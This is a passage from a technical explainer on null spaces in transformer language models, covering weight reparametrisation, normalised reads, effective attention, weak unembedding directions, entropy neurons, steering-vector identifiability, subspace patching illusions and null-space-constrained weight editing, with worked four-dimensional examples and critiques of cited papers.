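Both null spaces also stay the same, because an invertible matrix maps only zero to zero, but the singular values change. In the example, $\Lambda$ is a single number. If it is 100, the key matrix becomes $(0.01\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0)$ and the query matrix grows by a factor of 100. With a singular-value threshold of 0.1, the null space of the key matrix would then appear to be the whole space, although the head computes exactly what it did before.

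A small singular value of $W_K$ doesn't by itself show which directions matter to the head, even when compared with the largest one. For any key matrix of rank $d_h$, multiplying $W_K$ on the left by $\Lambda^{-\top} = (W_K W_K^\top)^{-1/2}$ makes all its singular values equal to 1. The value and output matrices can be rescaled in a similar way, since replacing $W_V$ with $\Lambda W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O \Lambda^{-1}$ leaves their product unchanged.

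Yao and colleagues work out how rotary encoding restricts this freedom. Rotary encoding groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. If the speeds all differ, the only allowed changes are to rotate each pair by a fixed angle and rescale it by its own factor. For a head of dimension 64, this leaves 64 free parameters instead of 4,096, which is still enough to change the singular values and the angles between keys.

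This has a practical consequence for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights can compute the same function while KeyDiff discards different tokens. They suggest a distance between keys that doesn't depend on $\Lambda$:

$$D(k_1, k_2)^2 = (k_1 - k_2)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]\, (k_1 - k_2)$$

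This distance is the average squared change in the unscaled score when one key replaces the other. For $A$ and $B$ it is $4\,\mathbb{E}[q^2]$. With $\Lambda = 100$, the difference between the keys shrinks from 2 to 0.02 and $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$ grows by a factor of 10,000, so the distance stays the same.

For the same reason, thresholds for an effective null space should apply to the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, or to the whole family $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$ in a model with rotary encoding. The gain should be folded in first. In a pre-norm model, the overall scale of $W_{OV}$ is still arbitrary. Doubling the embeddings and everything the blocks write to the stream doubles $W_{OV}$ but doesn't change the model's output, because normalisation removes the factor of two. A threshold relative to the largest singular value of $W_{OV}$ avoids this problem.

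### The null space of a normalised read

Folding leaves the division by the normalisation scale. For RMSNorm followed by a folded matrix $W$, the Jacobian at $x$ is $W$ times the one derived earlier:

$$J = \frac{1}{r}\, W \left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

To find its null space, split a change $\delta$ into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to it: $\delta = \alpha x + \delta_\perp$. The matrix in brackets removes $\alpha x$ and keeps $\delta_\perp$, so $J\delta = 0$ exactly when $W \delta_\perp = 0$. Therefore

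$$\mathrm{null}(J) = \mathrm{span}(x) \;\oplus\; \big(\mathrm{null}(W) \cap x^\perp\big)$$

where $x^\perp$ is the set of vectors perpendicular to $x$. Compared with the null space of $W$, this one normally gains the direction of $x$ and loses one dimension to the requirement of being perpendicular to $x$. For a GPT-2-sized head the dimension is therefore still 704, but the subspace is different at each input. (It is 705 if $x$ lies entirely within the 64 dimensions that $W$ reads.)

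At $A = (1,1,1,1)$, the null space of the normalised key consists of all vectors $\alpha(1,1,1,1) + (0, a, b, c)$ with $a + b + c = 0$. It contains $A$ but not $(0,0,1,0)$, while the reverse is true of the null space of $W_K$.

This subspace describes small changes, but some large changes also leave the output exactly the same. Let $x = u + z$, where $z$ lies in the null space of $W$ and $u$ is perpendicular to it. Replacing $z$ with any other vector of the same length in the null space doesn't change the output, because $Wx$ and $\lVert x \rVert$ stay the same. Multiplying $x$ by a positive factor doesn't change the output either. If the null space has 704 dimensions, the vectors $z$ of a fixed length form a 703-dimensional sphere, and rescaling adds one more dimension. These changes therefore span as many dimensions as the null space of $W$, but the resulting inputs form a curved surface.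 The Jacobian's null space is tangent to this surface at $x$.

For the example, these are the resulting verdicts on claims that an edit to token $A$ leaves its key at 1, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number:

| Edit | Claim that the key stays at 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add $(0, a, b, c)$ after normalisation | exact | $W_K$ reads only the first coordinate |
| Multiply $A$ by 3 | exact | RMSNorm cancels any positive factor |
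| Replace $A$ with $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ | exact | the length doesn't change |
| Add $\epsilon\,(0, 0, 1, -1)$ to $A$ | true to first order | the key falls by about $\epsilon^2/4$ |
| Add $\epsilon\,(0, 0, 1, 0)$ to $A$ | false | the key falls by about $\epsilon/4$ |

Adding a vector from the null space of $W$ only rescales the output of $W$, so at the query position it can't change which source position scores highest. If the head has a query bias, the highest-scoring position can change, because the edit rescales $W_Q x$ but not $b_Q$ and so can change the query's direction.

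### Attention patterns with the same output

A head also has a null space over token positions, which consists of changes to its attention weights that leave its output the same. Unlike the null spaces of the weight matrices, it depends on the input, because the values do. If $a$ is the vector of attention weights over $n$ source positions and $V$ has one row of values for each position, the head's output before $W_O$ is $a^\top V$. Since $V$ has $d_h$ columns, its rank is at most $d_h$, so at least $n - d_h$ dimensions of changes to $a$ have no effect.

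Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* to show that a head's output doesn't always determine its attention weights. The weights must also sum to one, which removes one more dimension and leaves at least $n - d_h - 1$ in which they can vary without changing the output. Softmax weights are always positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive. With heads of dimension 64, different attention patterns can therefore produce the same output whenever there are more than 65 source positions. With 1,000 positions, the weights can vary in at least 935 dimensions. The changes may have to be tiny if one position has nearly all the weight.

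We can show this by adding a third source token, $C = (0, 0, 1, 1)$, to the example. Its key and value are 0 after RMSNorm, so the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 1, $-1$ and 0. Attention weights of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $(0.55, 0.35, 0.1)$ both give an output of 0.2. Moving weight from $C$ to $A$ and $B$ in equal amounts never changes the output.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, argue that an alternative pattern of attention weights counts only if queries and keys could produce it. The matrix of scores for all pairs of positions can't have a rank higher than the dimension of the keys, a limit that Brunner and colleagues didn't impose. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are determined more often than Brunner and colleagues' proof suggests, but not always. They propose making keys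 smaller or values wider, and report that this didn't harm performance on text classification.

The objection is stronger if the keys are fixed. In the example the scores are $q$, $-q$ and 0, so the product of $A$'s and $B$'s weights always equals the square of $C$'s weight. Neither of the two patterns above satisfies this. The output also always increases with $q$, so each output corresponds to only one pattern that this head can produce. More generally, a 64-dimensional query controls a 64-dimensional output, and if the covariance of values and keys is invertible, every small change in the query changes the output. The null space over positions is therefore better evidence about which parts of an observed pattern affect the output than about which other patterns the head could have produced.

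Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention pattern $a$ that has no effect on the output. They subtract the projection of $a$ onto the null space of $V^\top$ and call the result "effective attention". In the example, weights of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ become $(0.1, -0.1, 0)$. The new weights give the same output of 0.2, but one is negative and they don't sum to one.

In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as inputs get longer. BERT's middle layers appear to attend heavily to the token that separates two sentences, but this pattern disappears in effective attention, so it contributes little to the heads' outputs.

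Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on five language tasks. They computed the null space from the singular value decomposition of $V$ and sorted the attention patterns with a trained classifier. For textual entailment, vertical stripes, in which most positions attend to the same few tokens, made up 27.9% of patterns in ordinary attention and 11.5% in effective attention. Blocks, in which the tokens of a sentence attend to one another, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. For sentiment, blocks became slightly rarer. The classifier was trained on ordinary attention, so it may be less reliable on patterns with negative weights. In the last layer, effective attention gave less weight to punctuation and, except in the sentiment task, to the separator. It did not give less weight to the special token that begins each input, although Brunner and colleagues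 had expected that token to lose importance too.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, want weights that people can still read as probabilities. They remove only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the weights' sum, and call the result "efficient attention". The new weights sum to one, but they can be negative, contrary to the paper's claim. With the same three values, weights of $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ become about $(0.82, -0.15, 0.33)$. The paper's proof holds for two positions, but its extension to more positions fails.

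Both corrections also depend on the values staying the same. Suppose an edit changes $C$'s value from 0 to 1 while the pattern stays at $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The output rises by 0.2, which is $C$'s ordinary attention weight. $C$'s effective attention is 0 and its efficient attention is 0.33, so neither predicts the effect of the edit. Effective attention is useful for describing how a head produced a particular output, but predicting the effect of changing a token's value requires the original weights.

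## Approximate null spaces and what models do with them

The unembedding matrix has tens of thousands of rows but only a few thousand columns, so unlike a head's query or key matrix, it need not map any direction to exactly zero. Researchers instead define its effective null space as the directions with singular values below a chosen threshold. In several experiments, models relied heavily on these directions.

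### Four kinds of null space

Researchers use the term "null space" for at least four different sets of directions:

- Directions that a weight matrix shrinks to almost nothing, which are its singular vectors with small singular values. These depend only on the weights.
- Directions along which the activations hardly vary on some collection of text.
- Directions along which a small change hardly affects a later output. These make up the approximate null space of a Jacobian, and they depend on the input.
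- Directions that a probe ignores. A single probe in $d$ dimensions ignores $d - 1$ of them, whatever the model does with them.

In the four-dimensional example, let the data be $A = (1,1,1,1)$ and $B = (-1,-1,1,1)$. Let the weight matrix be $W_K$, which reads the first coordinate, and let the probe read the second, which separates $A$ from $B$ perfectly. We take the Jacobian of the normalised key at $A$.

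| Direction | $W_K$ ignores it | $A$ and $B$ don't differ along it | Jacobian ignores it | Probe ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1,0)$ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $(1,-1,0,0)$ | no | yes | no | no |
| $(0,1,-1,0)$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | no | no | yes | no |

No two columns agree. The second row shows how a common mistake can arise when editing activations. The data never vary along $(1,-1,0,0)$, so analysing the data would lead us to discard this direction, but an edit along it changes the key.

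A small singular value also says little unless we know how large the activations are along that direction. If a matrix has singular values $\sigma_k$ and input directions $v_k$, the squared length of its output is

$$\lVert W x \rVert^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, (v_k^\top x)^2$$

The matrix from the first section, with singular values 3 and 0.01, maps the input $(1, 600)$ to $(3, 6)$. The second direction contributes the larger part of the output even though its singular value is so small.

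### Flat weights, low-rank scores

Real attention heads also show a mismatch between weights and data. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) compared the QK matrices of five models, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, with the attention scores they produced on 256-token passages from five books. (This is a different Lee from the two cited earlier.) Before the comparison, Lee subtracted each query's average score, because it doesn't affect the softmax output.

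Each head's QK matrix had up to 64 or 128 singular components. In the median head, it took 38 to 75 of them to reach 90% of the matrix's total squared size, but only 2 to 11 to reach 90% for the scores. A 90% threshold would therefore keep most of a head's directions if applied to the weights, but drop most of them if applied to the scores.

Lee concludes that the important directions change with every context, so that a fixed projection can't compress the stored keys. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it counts how many components each text needs without checking whether different texts need the same ones. If they do, a fixed projection chosen from data could still work, although the flat spectrum means that the weights alone don't reveal a good one.

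Components that contribute little to the scores can still affect the attention weights after softmax. The ten strongest components held at least 90% of the variance in every model. When Lee kept only those ten, the attention weights at a typical query position changed by a total of 0.31 to 0.46, so about 16% to 23% of the attention moved to different positions.

### Deleting the strongest and the weakest directions

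A direct way to test a weak direction is to delete it from the weights. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, did this to the query and key matrices in layers 16 to 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their "spectral tail" is the upper end of the spectrum, the largest 1% of singular values, which in a head of dimension 128 is two directions per matrix. These were the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

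| Deleted from each query and key matrix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Strongest 1% of directions | 32.7% |
| Weakest 50% of directions | 57.9% |

This is the best evidence here that weak directions can be negligible, but it covers one task and nine layers. It also depends on the singular values of separate query and key matrices, which can change without changing what the head computes.

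Deleting the strongest directions does more damage than an edit of the same size in random directions. Across five reasoning benchmarks, deleting them lowered the average score from 57.9 to 35.1, while a random edit of the same rank and norm lowered it only to 54.8. The same kind of comparison favoured the learned directions over random ones in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant. Deleting the learned directions raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.10, so average prediction error would have been a poor guide to the drop in benchmark scores.

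These spectra are hard to reconcile with Lee's. Shihab and colleagues measure concentration by $(\sum_k \sigma_k^2)^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^4$, which equals $n$ when $n$ directions are equally strong and the rest are zero. Their median for products of query and key matrices in Mistral 7B is 6.9, while Lee's figures for the same model's median head imply roughly 60. Shihab and colleagues chose layers with unusually concentrated spectra, which should explain part of this ninefold difference but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

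### Attention sinks in the unembedding's weak directions

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the three sizes of Llama 2 and called the weakest 5% of the unembedding matrix's singular directions "dark", because methods that project activations onto the vocabulary barely detect them. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this is 256 of 5,120 directions.

Removing those directions from the residual stream after an early layer sharply raised the loss on a sample of 405 web texts, which suggests that they hold more than noise. Most of the increase came from a single token, the marker that begins every sequence.

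Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere. Many heads put the spare weight on the first token, which is called an **attention sink**. In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector at this position, almost entirely in the weak directions, and the last few layers erase it. Cancedda suggests that the weak directions suit sinks because what a head copies from a sink should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible.

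Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Cancedda replaced the filtered components with those from another text at the same position. Every text starts with the same token, so this left the sink intact while disturbing every other position. The sharp rise in loss disappeared. In the second, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the rise in loss returned.

He then built a filter that keeps the weakest 5% of directions and removes those just above them. Removing 25% of all directions this way after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. The increase is small for so large a deletion, but it still raises perplexity by 31%.

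### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Sinks affect the output through attention. The weak directions can also affect it at the very end of the network, through normalisation. If $z$ lies in these directions, then $W_U z \approx 0$, and with RMSNorm the logits after adding $z$ to the final vector are

$$\frac{W_U (x + z)}{r(x + z)} \approx \frac{r(x)}{r(x+z)} \cdot \frac{W_U x}{r(x)}$$

If $z$ makes the vector longer, every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same but the probabilities become more even.

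Suppose that in the four-dimensional example one token's logit is the first normalised coordinate and another token's logit is its negative. At $A$ the logits are 1 and $-1$, and the first token has probability 0.881. Adding 2.606 to the third coordinate, which has zero weight in both tokens' unembedding rows, doubles the vector's length. Normalisation therefore halves the logits to 0.5 and $-0.5$, and the probability falls to 0.731. If the normalisation scale were frozen, the same edit would appear to have no effect on the probability.

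Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way in the last MLP of several models. Earlier researchers had noticed GPT-2 neurons with large output weights but almost no effect on the logits, and named them **entropy neurons** because they changed the entropy (the spread) of the next-token distribution. Training usually penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

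In GPT-2 small, the singular values of the unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero for about the last 12 of its 768 directions. Six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those 12. Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over a dataset and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the final LayerNorm scale held fixed. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases fixing the scale removed most of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group of neurons in Llama 2 7B, where they defined the null space as the weakest 40 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions.

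The same structure also appears in sparse autoencoders. Their features, called latents, should rarely be active, but some are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, first checked that these dense latents aren't a by-product of training. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents and trained a new autoencoder on the remaining activations, and almost no dense latents appeared.

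Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, 0.4% of latents were noticeably aligned with the unembedding's ten weakest directions, and these latents made up 40% of all dense latents. Ablating some of them changed output entropy much more than ablating 50 random latents did. For the pair that Sun and colleagues examined most closely, freezing the RMSNorm scale made this change much smaller. Other aligned latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so the weak directions probably serve other purposes as well.

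Entropy neurons may also influence which answer a model gives. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts that state a falsehood and then begin to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France"), or with something else. They ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. Of the answers that had come from neither context nor memory, 2.5% switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Of the answers from memory, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

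These effects are small, and the final normalisation scale can't explain all of them. Tighidet and colleagues always took the highest-ranked token, and multiplying every logit by the same positive factor doesn't change which token that is. Rescaling can change the ranking in models whose final LayerNorm has a bias, because the bias adds a fixed amount to each logit that isn't rescaled with the rest. But Llama-3-8B has no such bias, and its corresponding figure was still 6.2%. Those switches must come from the neurons' direct effects on the logits, which are small but not zero.

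### Weak directions and the use of context

Cancedda's experiments suggested that, outside the first token, the weak directions mattered little. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested this in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They left the first token unchanged in every experiment and again used the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions (205 of 4,096).

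In the first experiment, each input was a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string again. Language models normally predict the second half almost perfectly by copying. Kuleshova and colleagues swapped the weak components between inputs over four consecutive layers, then restored each vector's original length so that the edit couldn't act by changing it. The swap cut copying accuracy by up to 95% in Qwen, with a smaller drop in Llama.

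The control was the same swap in directions from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, with enough directions swapped to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. It left copying in Qwen largely intact.

The second experiment used questions with a passage that contradicts what the model has memorised, and questions that it has to answer from memory. Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the weak components among the positions of each input in layers 20 to 23. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer in the passage (NQ-Swap and ConflictQA) or the correct answer from memory (Cities):

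| Model and test | No edit | Middle directions shuffled | Weak directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama, Cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen stopped relying on the passage but could still recall facts. The remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible answer became more likely by almost the same amount, so Qwen had not switched specifically to answering from memory.

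It took 2,648 middle directions in Qwen to do as much general damage as the 205 weak ones. One reason is that the weak components are large, making up 77% of the stream's length at the last layer in Qwen and 58% in Llama. They also accounted for 11% and 25% of the logit vector's length, so even their direct effect on the output isn't negligible at that layer.

The effect grew with the number of weak directions, with no clear cutoff. Qwen's score on NQ-Swap fell to 0.76 with the weakest 32 directions, 0.63 with 64, 0.37 with 128 and 0.22 with 205. Making the weak components larger increased the use of context in both models, and making them smaller reduced it. In Llama, the gain peaked at a modest increase.

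These results are compatible with Cancedda's. He measured average loss on web text, where few tokens depend on copying a specific item from earlier in the input. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that average loss rose little in most layers. The attention heads before the unembedding can also read directions that the unembedding ignores. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the model uses the weak directions to steer later attention heads, but they haven't traced the mechanism.

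Ablating entropy neurons slightly increased copying from context. This result and the previous one can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because entropy neurons are in the last MLP, which runs after all the attention heads.

### Whether a steering vector is unique

Large null spaces would also affect what researchers can learn from steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effect on outputs can't show that its direction represents a concept. If $J$ is the Jacobian from a layer's activations to the logits and $J v_0 = 0$, then

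$$J(v + v_0) = J v$$

To first order, $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and any nonzero null space supplies infinitely many such vectors.

The four-dimensional head has an exact example. Adding $v = (2,2,0,0)$ to $B$ gives $(1,1,1,1)$, and adding $v' = (2,2,-2,0)$ gives $(1,1,-1,1)$. The two results have the same length, key and value, so the head gives the same output for both. The same holds when we add each vector to $A$. Yet the cosine similarity of $v$ and $v'$ is only 0.82.

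The general proof has a gap. Equivalence requires the same outputs on *every* prompt, but $J$ differs between prompts, so $v_0$ must be in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Normalisation before the unembedding guarantees at least one null direction for the prediction at the edited position, a change that only lengthens the final vector. That direction will generally differ between prompts, so there may be no nonzero vector that works for all of them. In that case, the argument requires a large *approximate* null space that many prompts share.

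Venkatesh and Kurapath report effective ranks of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, and treat the remaining dimensions as a null space. These numbers can't support that conclusion, for several reasons:

- They are ranks of the covariance of activations, not of the Jacobian. They describe where the data vary, as the paper acknowledges.
- The covariance came from 200 prompts. With one vector per prompt, as the paper's definitions imply, its rank can't exceed 199, even if the model uses all 4,096 dimensions.
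- Both ranks are below 199, so the threshold determined the exact values. It was an absolute cutoff of 0.01, which depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 would multiply the covariance by 100 and could raise both ranks.
- The reported null fractions of 94.3% and 86.1% don't match the models' widths. With 4,096 and 2,048 dimensions they should be 98.6% and 93.2%. The published values are what one gets by dividing by 1,000.

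A more direct test adds a random vector $v_\perp$, perpendicular to $v$, to the steering vector. When $v_\perp$ was as long as $v$, it moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector had, whereas a vector in the null space would have left them unchanged.

The paper instead emphasises the ratio of the effect of adding $v_\perp$ to the effect of replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. This ratio was always below 1, ranging from 0.47 to 0.73. But the random vector is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so replacing $v$ with it is a change about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding $v_\perp$. A linear map with no null space that treats all directions alike would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and four of the five values for Qwen are between 0.71 and 0.73.

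The evidence from generated text is also weak. Classifiers scored the text for traits such as politeness, and adding a perpendicular vector usually changed the scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations. But in one set of prompts, the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness changed by around 0.7 standard deviations. In another comparison, two steering vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine similarity of $-0.54$ but produced text with similar scores. This could mean that the vectors are equivalent, as the paper concludes, but it could equally mean that neither vector changed sentiment much by this measure.

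The weaker claim still seems right. Successful steering shows that a vector works, but not whether other vectors would work as well. But this follows from the algebra, and the measured ranks add little evidence for it.

### The patching illusion

Null spaces can also make a direction look more important than it is. Subspace patching replaces an activation's component along one direction with the component from another input. If this changes the output as a change in some feature would, researchers may conclude that the direction stores the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this conclusion can be wrong.

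Suppose the third coordinate stores a feature, so one input gives $(1,1,1,1)$ and another gives $(1,1,-1,1)$. The value matrix reads only the second coordinate, so the value after RMSNorm is 1 for both, and copying the whole vector from the first input to the second leaves the value unchanged. Patching only along $(0,1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ does change it. The two inputs differ by $(0,0,2,0)$, whose component along this direction is $(0,1,1,0)$. Adding that component to $(1,1,-1,1)$ gives $(1,2,0,1)$, which raises the value after RMSNorm to 1.63.

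The patched direction combines the third coordinate, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect the value matrix's output, with the second, which affects the output but doesn't vary with the feature. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the third coordinate to change the second, which never happens when the model runs normally. The learned directions discussed earlier, which can draw attention to a position by changing its key, rely on the same weakness.

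Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most people would accept can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply has merit because a head's value matrix ignores hundreds of dimensions and almost any direction has some component among them, so finding such a component proves little by itself. Copying the whole activation as well is more informative. In the example, patching one direction changes the value, but copying the whole activation doesn't. This mismatch is a warning but doesn't prove an illusion, because copying the whole activation could also bring in a second feature that cancels the first.

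### Editing weights within a data null space

Editing a model's weights is a case where the null space of the *data* is the right one to use. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, changes facts that a model has stored in its MLPs while trying to leave other facts alone. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the vectors that a weight matrix $W$ receives for the facts to preserve, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. AlphaEdit restricts the change in the weights to the form $\Delta P$, so that

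$$(W + \Delta P)\, K_0 = W K_0 + \Delta P K_0 = W K_0$$

The matrix gives exactly the same outputs as before for every preserved fact.

In the four-dimensional example, let $W_V = (0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0)$, which gives $A$ the value 1 and $B$ the value $-1$. The vector $(1,-1,0,0)$ is perpendicular to both $A$ and $B$, so adding twice this vector to $W_V$ leaves their values unchanged. The result is $(2\;\;{-1}\;\;0\;\;0)$, which changes the value of a new token $(1,-1,1,1)$ from $-1$ to 3.

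The guarantee covers only the vectors in $K_0$. The token $(-1,1,1,1)$ wasn't among them, and the same edit changes its value from 1 to $-3$. The vectors from a large sample of real facts vary at least a little in almost every direction, so they leave no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which these vectors are small enough as part of the null space, which makes the preservation approximate.

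In the experiments published with the method, models edited with the projection kept their general language abilities much better over long sequences of edits than models edited without it. But the space for new edits is limited. In the example, preserving the new token as well would leave only one dimension for all later edits.

### Testing whether a direction is unread

Anyone who claims that a model doesn't use a direction should specify whether they mean one matrix, one layer or everything that comes later. Four tests then help to decide whether the claim is justified.

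It helps to test several thresholds when defining the null space. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding's singular values drop suddenly, which gives a natural cutoff. In Qwen3-8B, the effect on the use of context grew steadily as more directions were added to the null space, so any single cutoff there is arbitrary.

The effect of removing weak directions should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random ones. This control would change the activations much less, because a random 5% of directions would hold about 22% of a vector's length, while Kuleshova and colleagues found 58% and 77% in the weak ones. A second control should therefore match the size of the change to the activations.

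**Changes should be of realistic size.** In the example with two output tokens, adding 0.1 to the unread third coordinate lowers the first token's probability only from 0.881 to 0.875, but adding 2.606 lowers it to 0.731. Swapping in components from other inputs keeps each component within its usual range. The evaluation should also include tasks that could plausibly depend on the direction, since large failures can be missed when only the average loss is measured.

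Repeating the edit with the later normalisation scales frozen separates direct effects from effects through normalisation. If the effect disappears, the matrices don't read the direction, but the model still responds to it through the vector's length. If the effect remains, some later component reads the direction. Freezing the attention patterns as well can then show whether the direction acts through a head's queries and keys.
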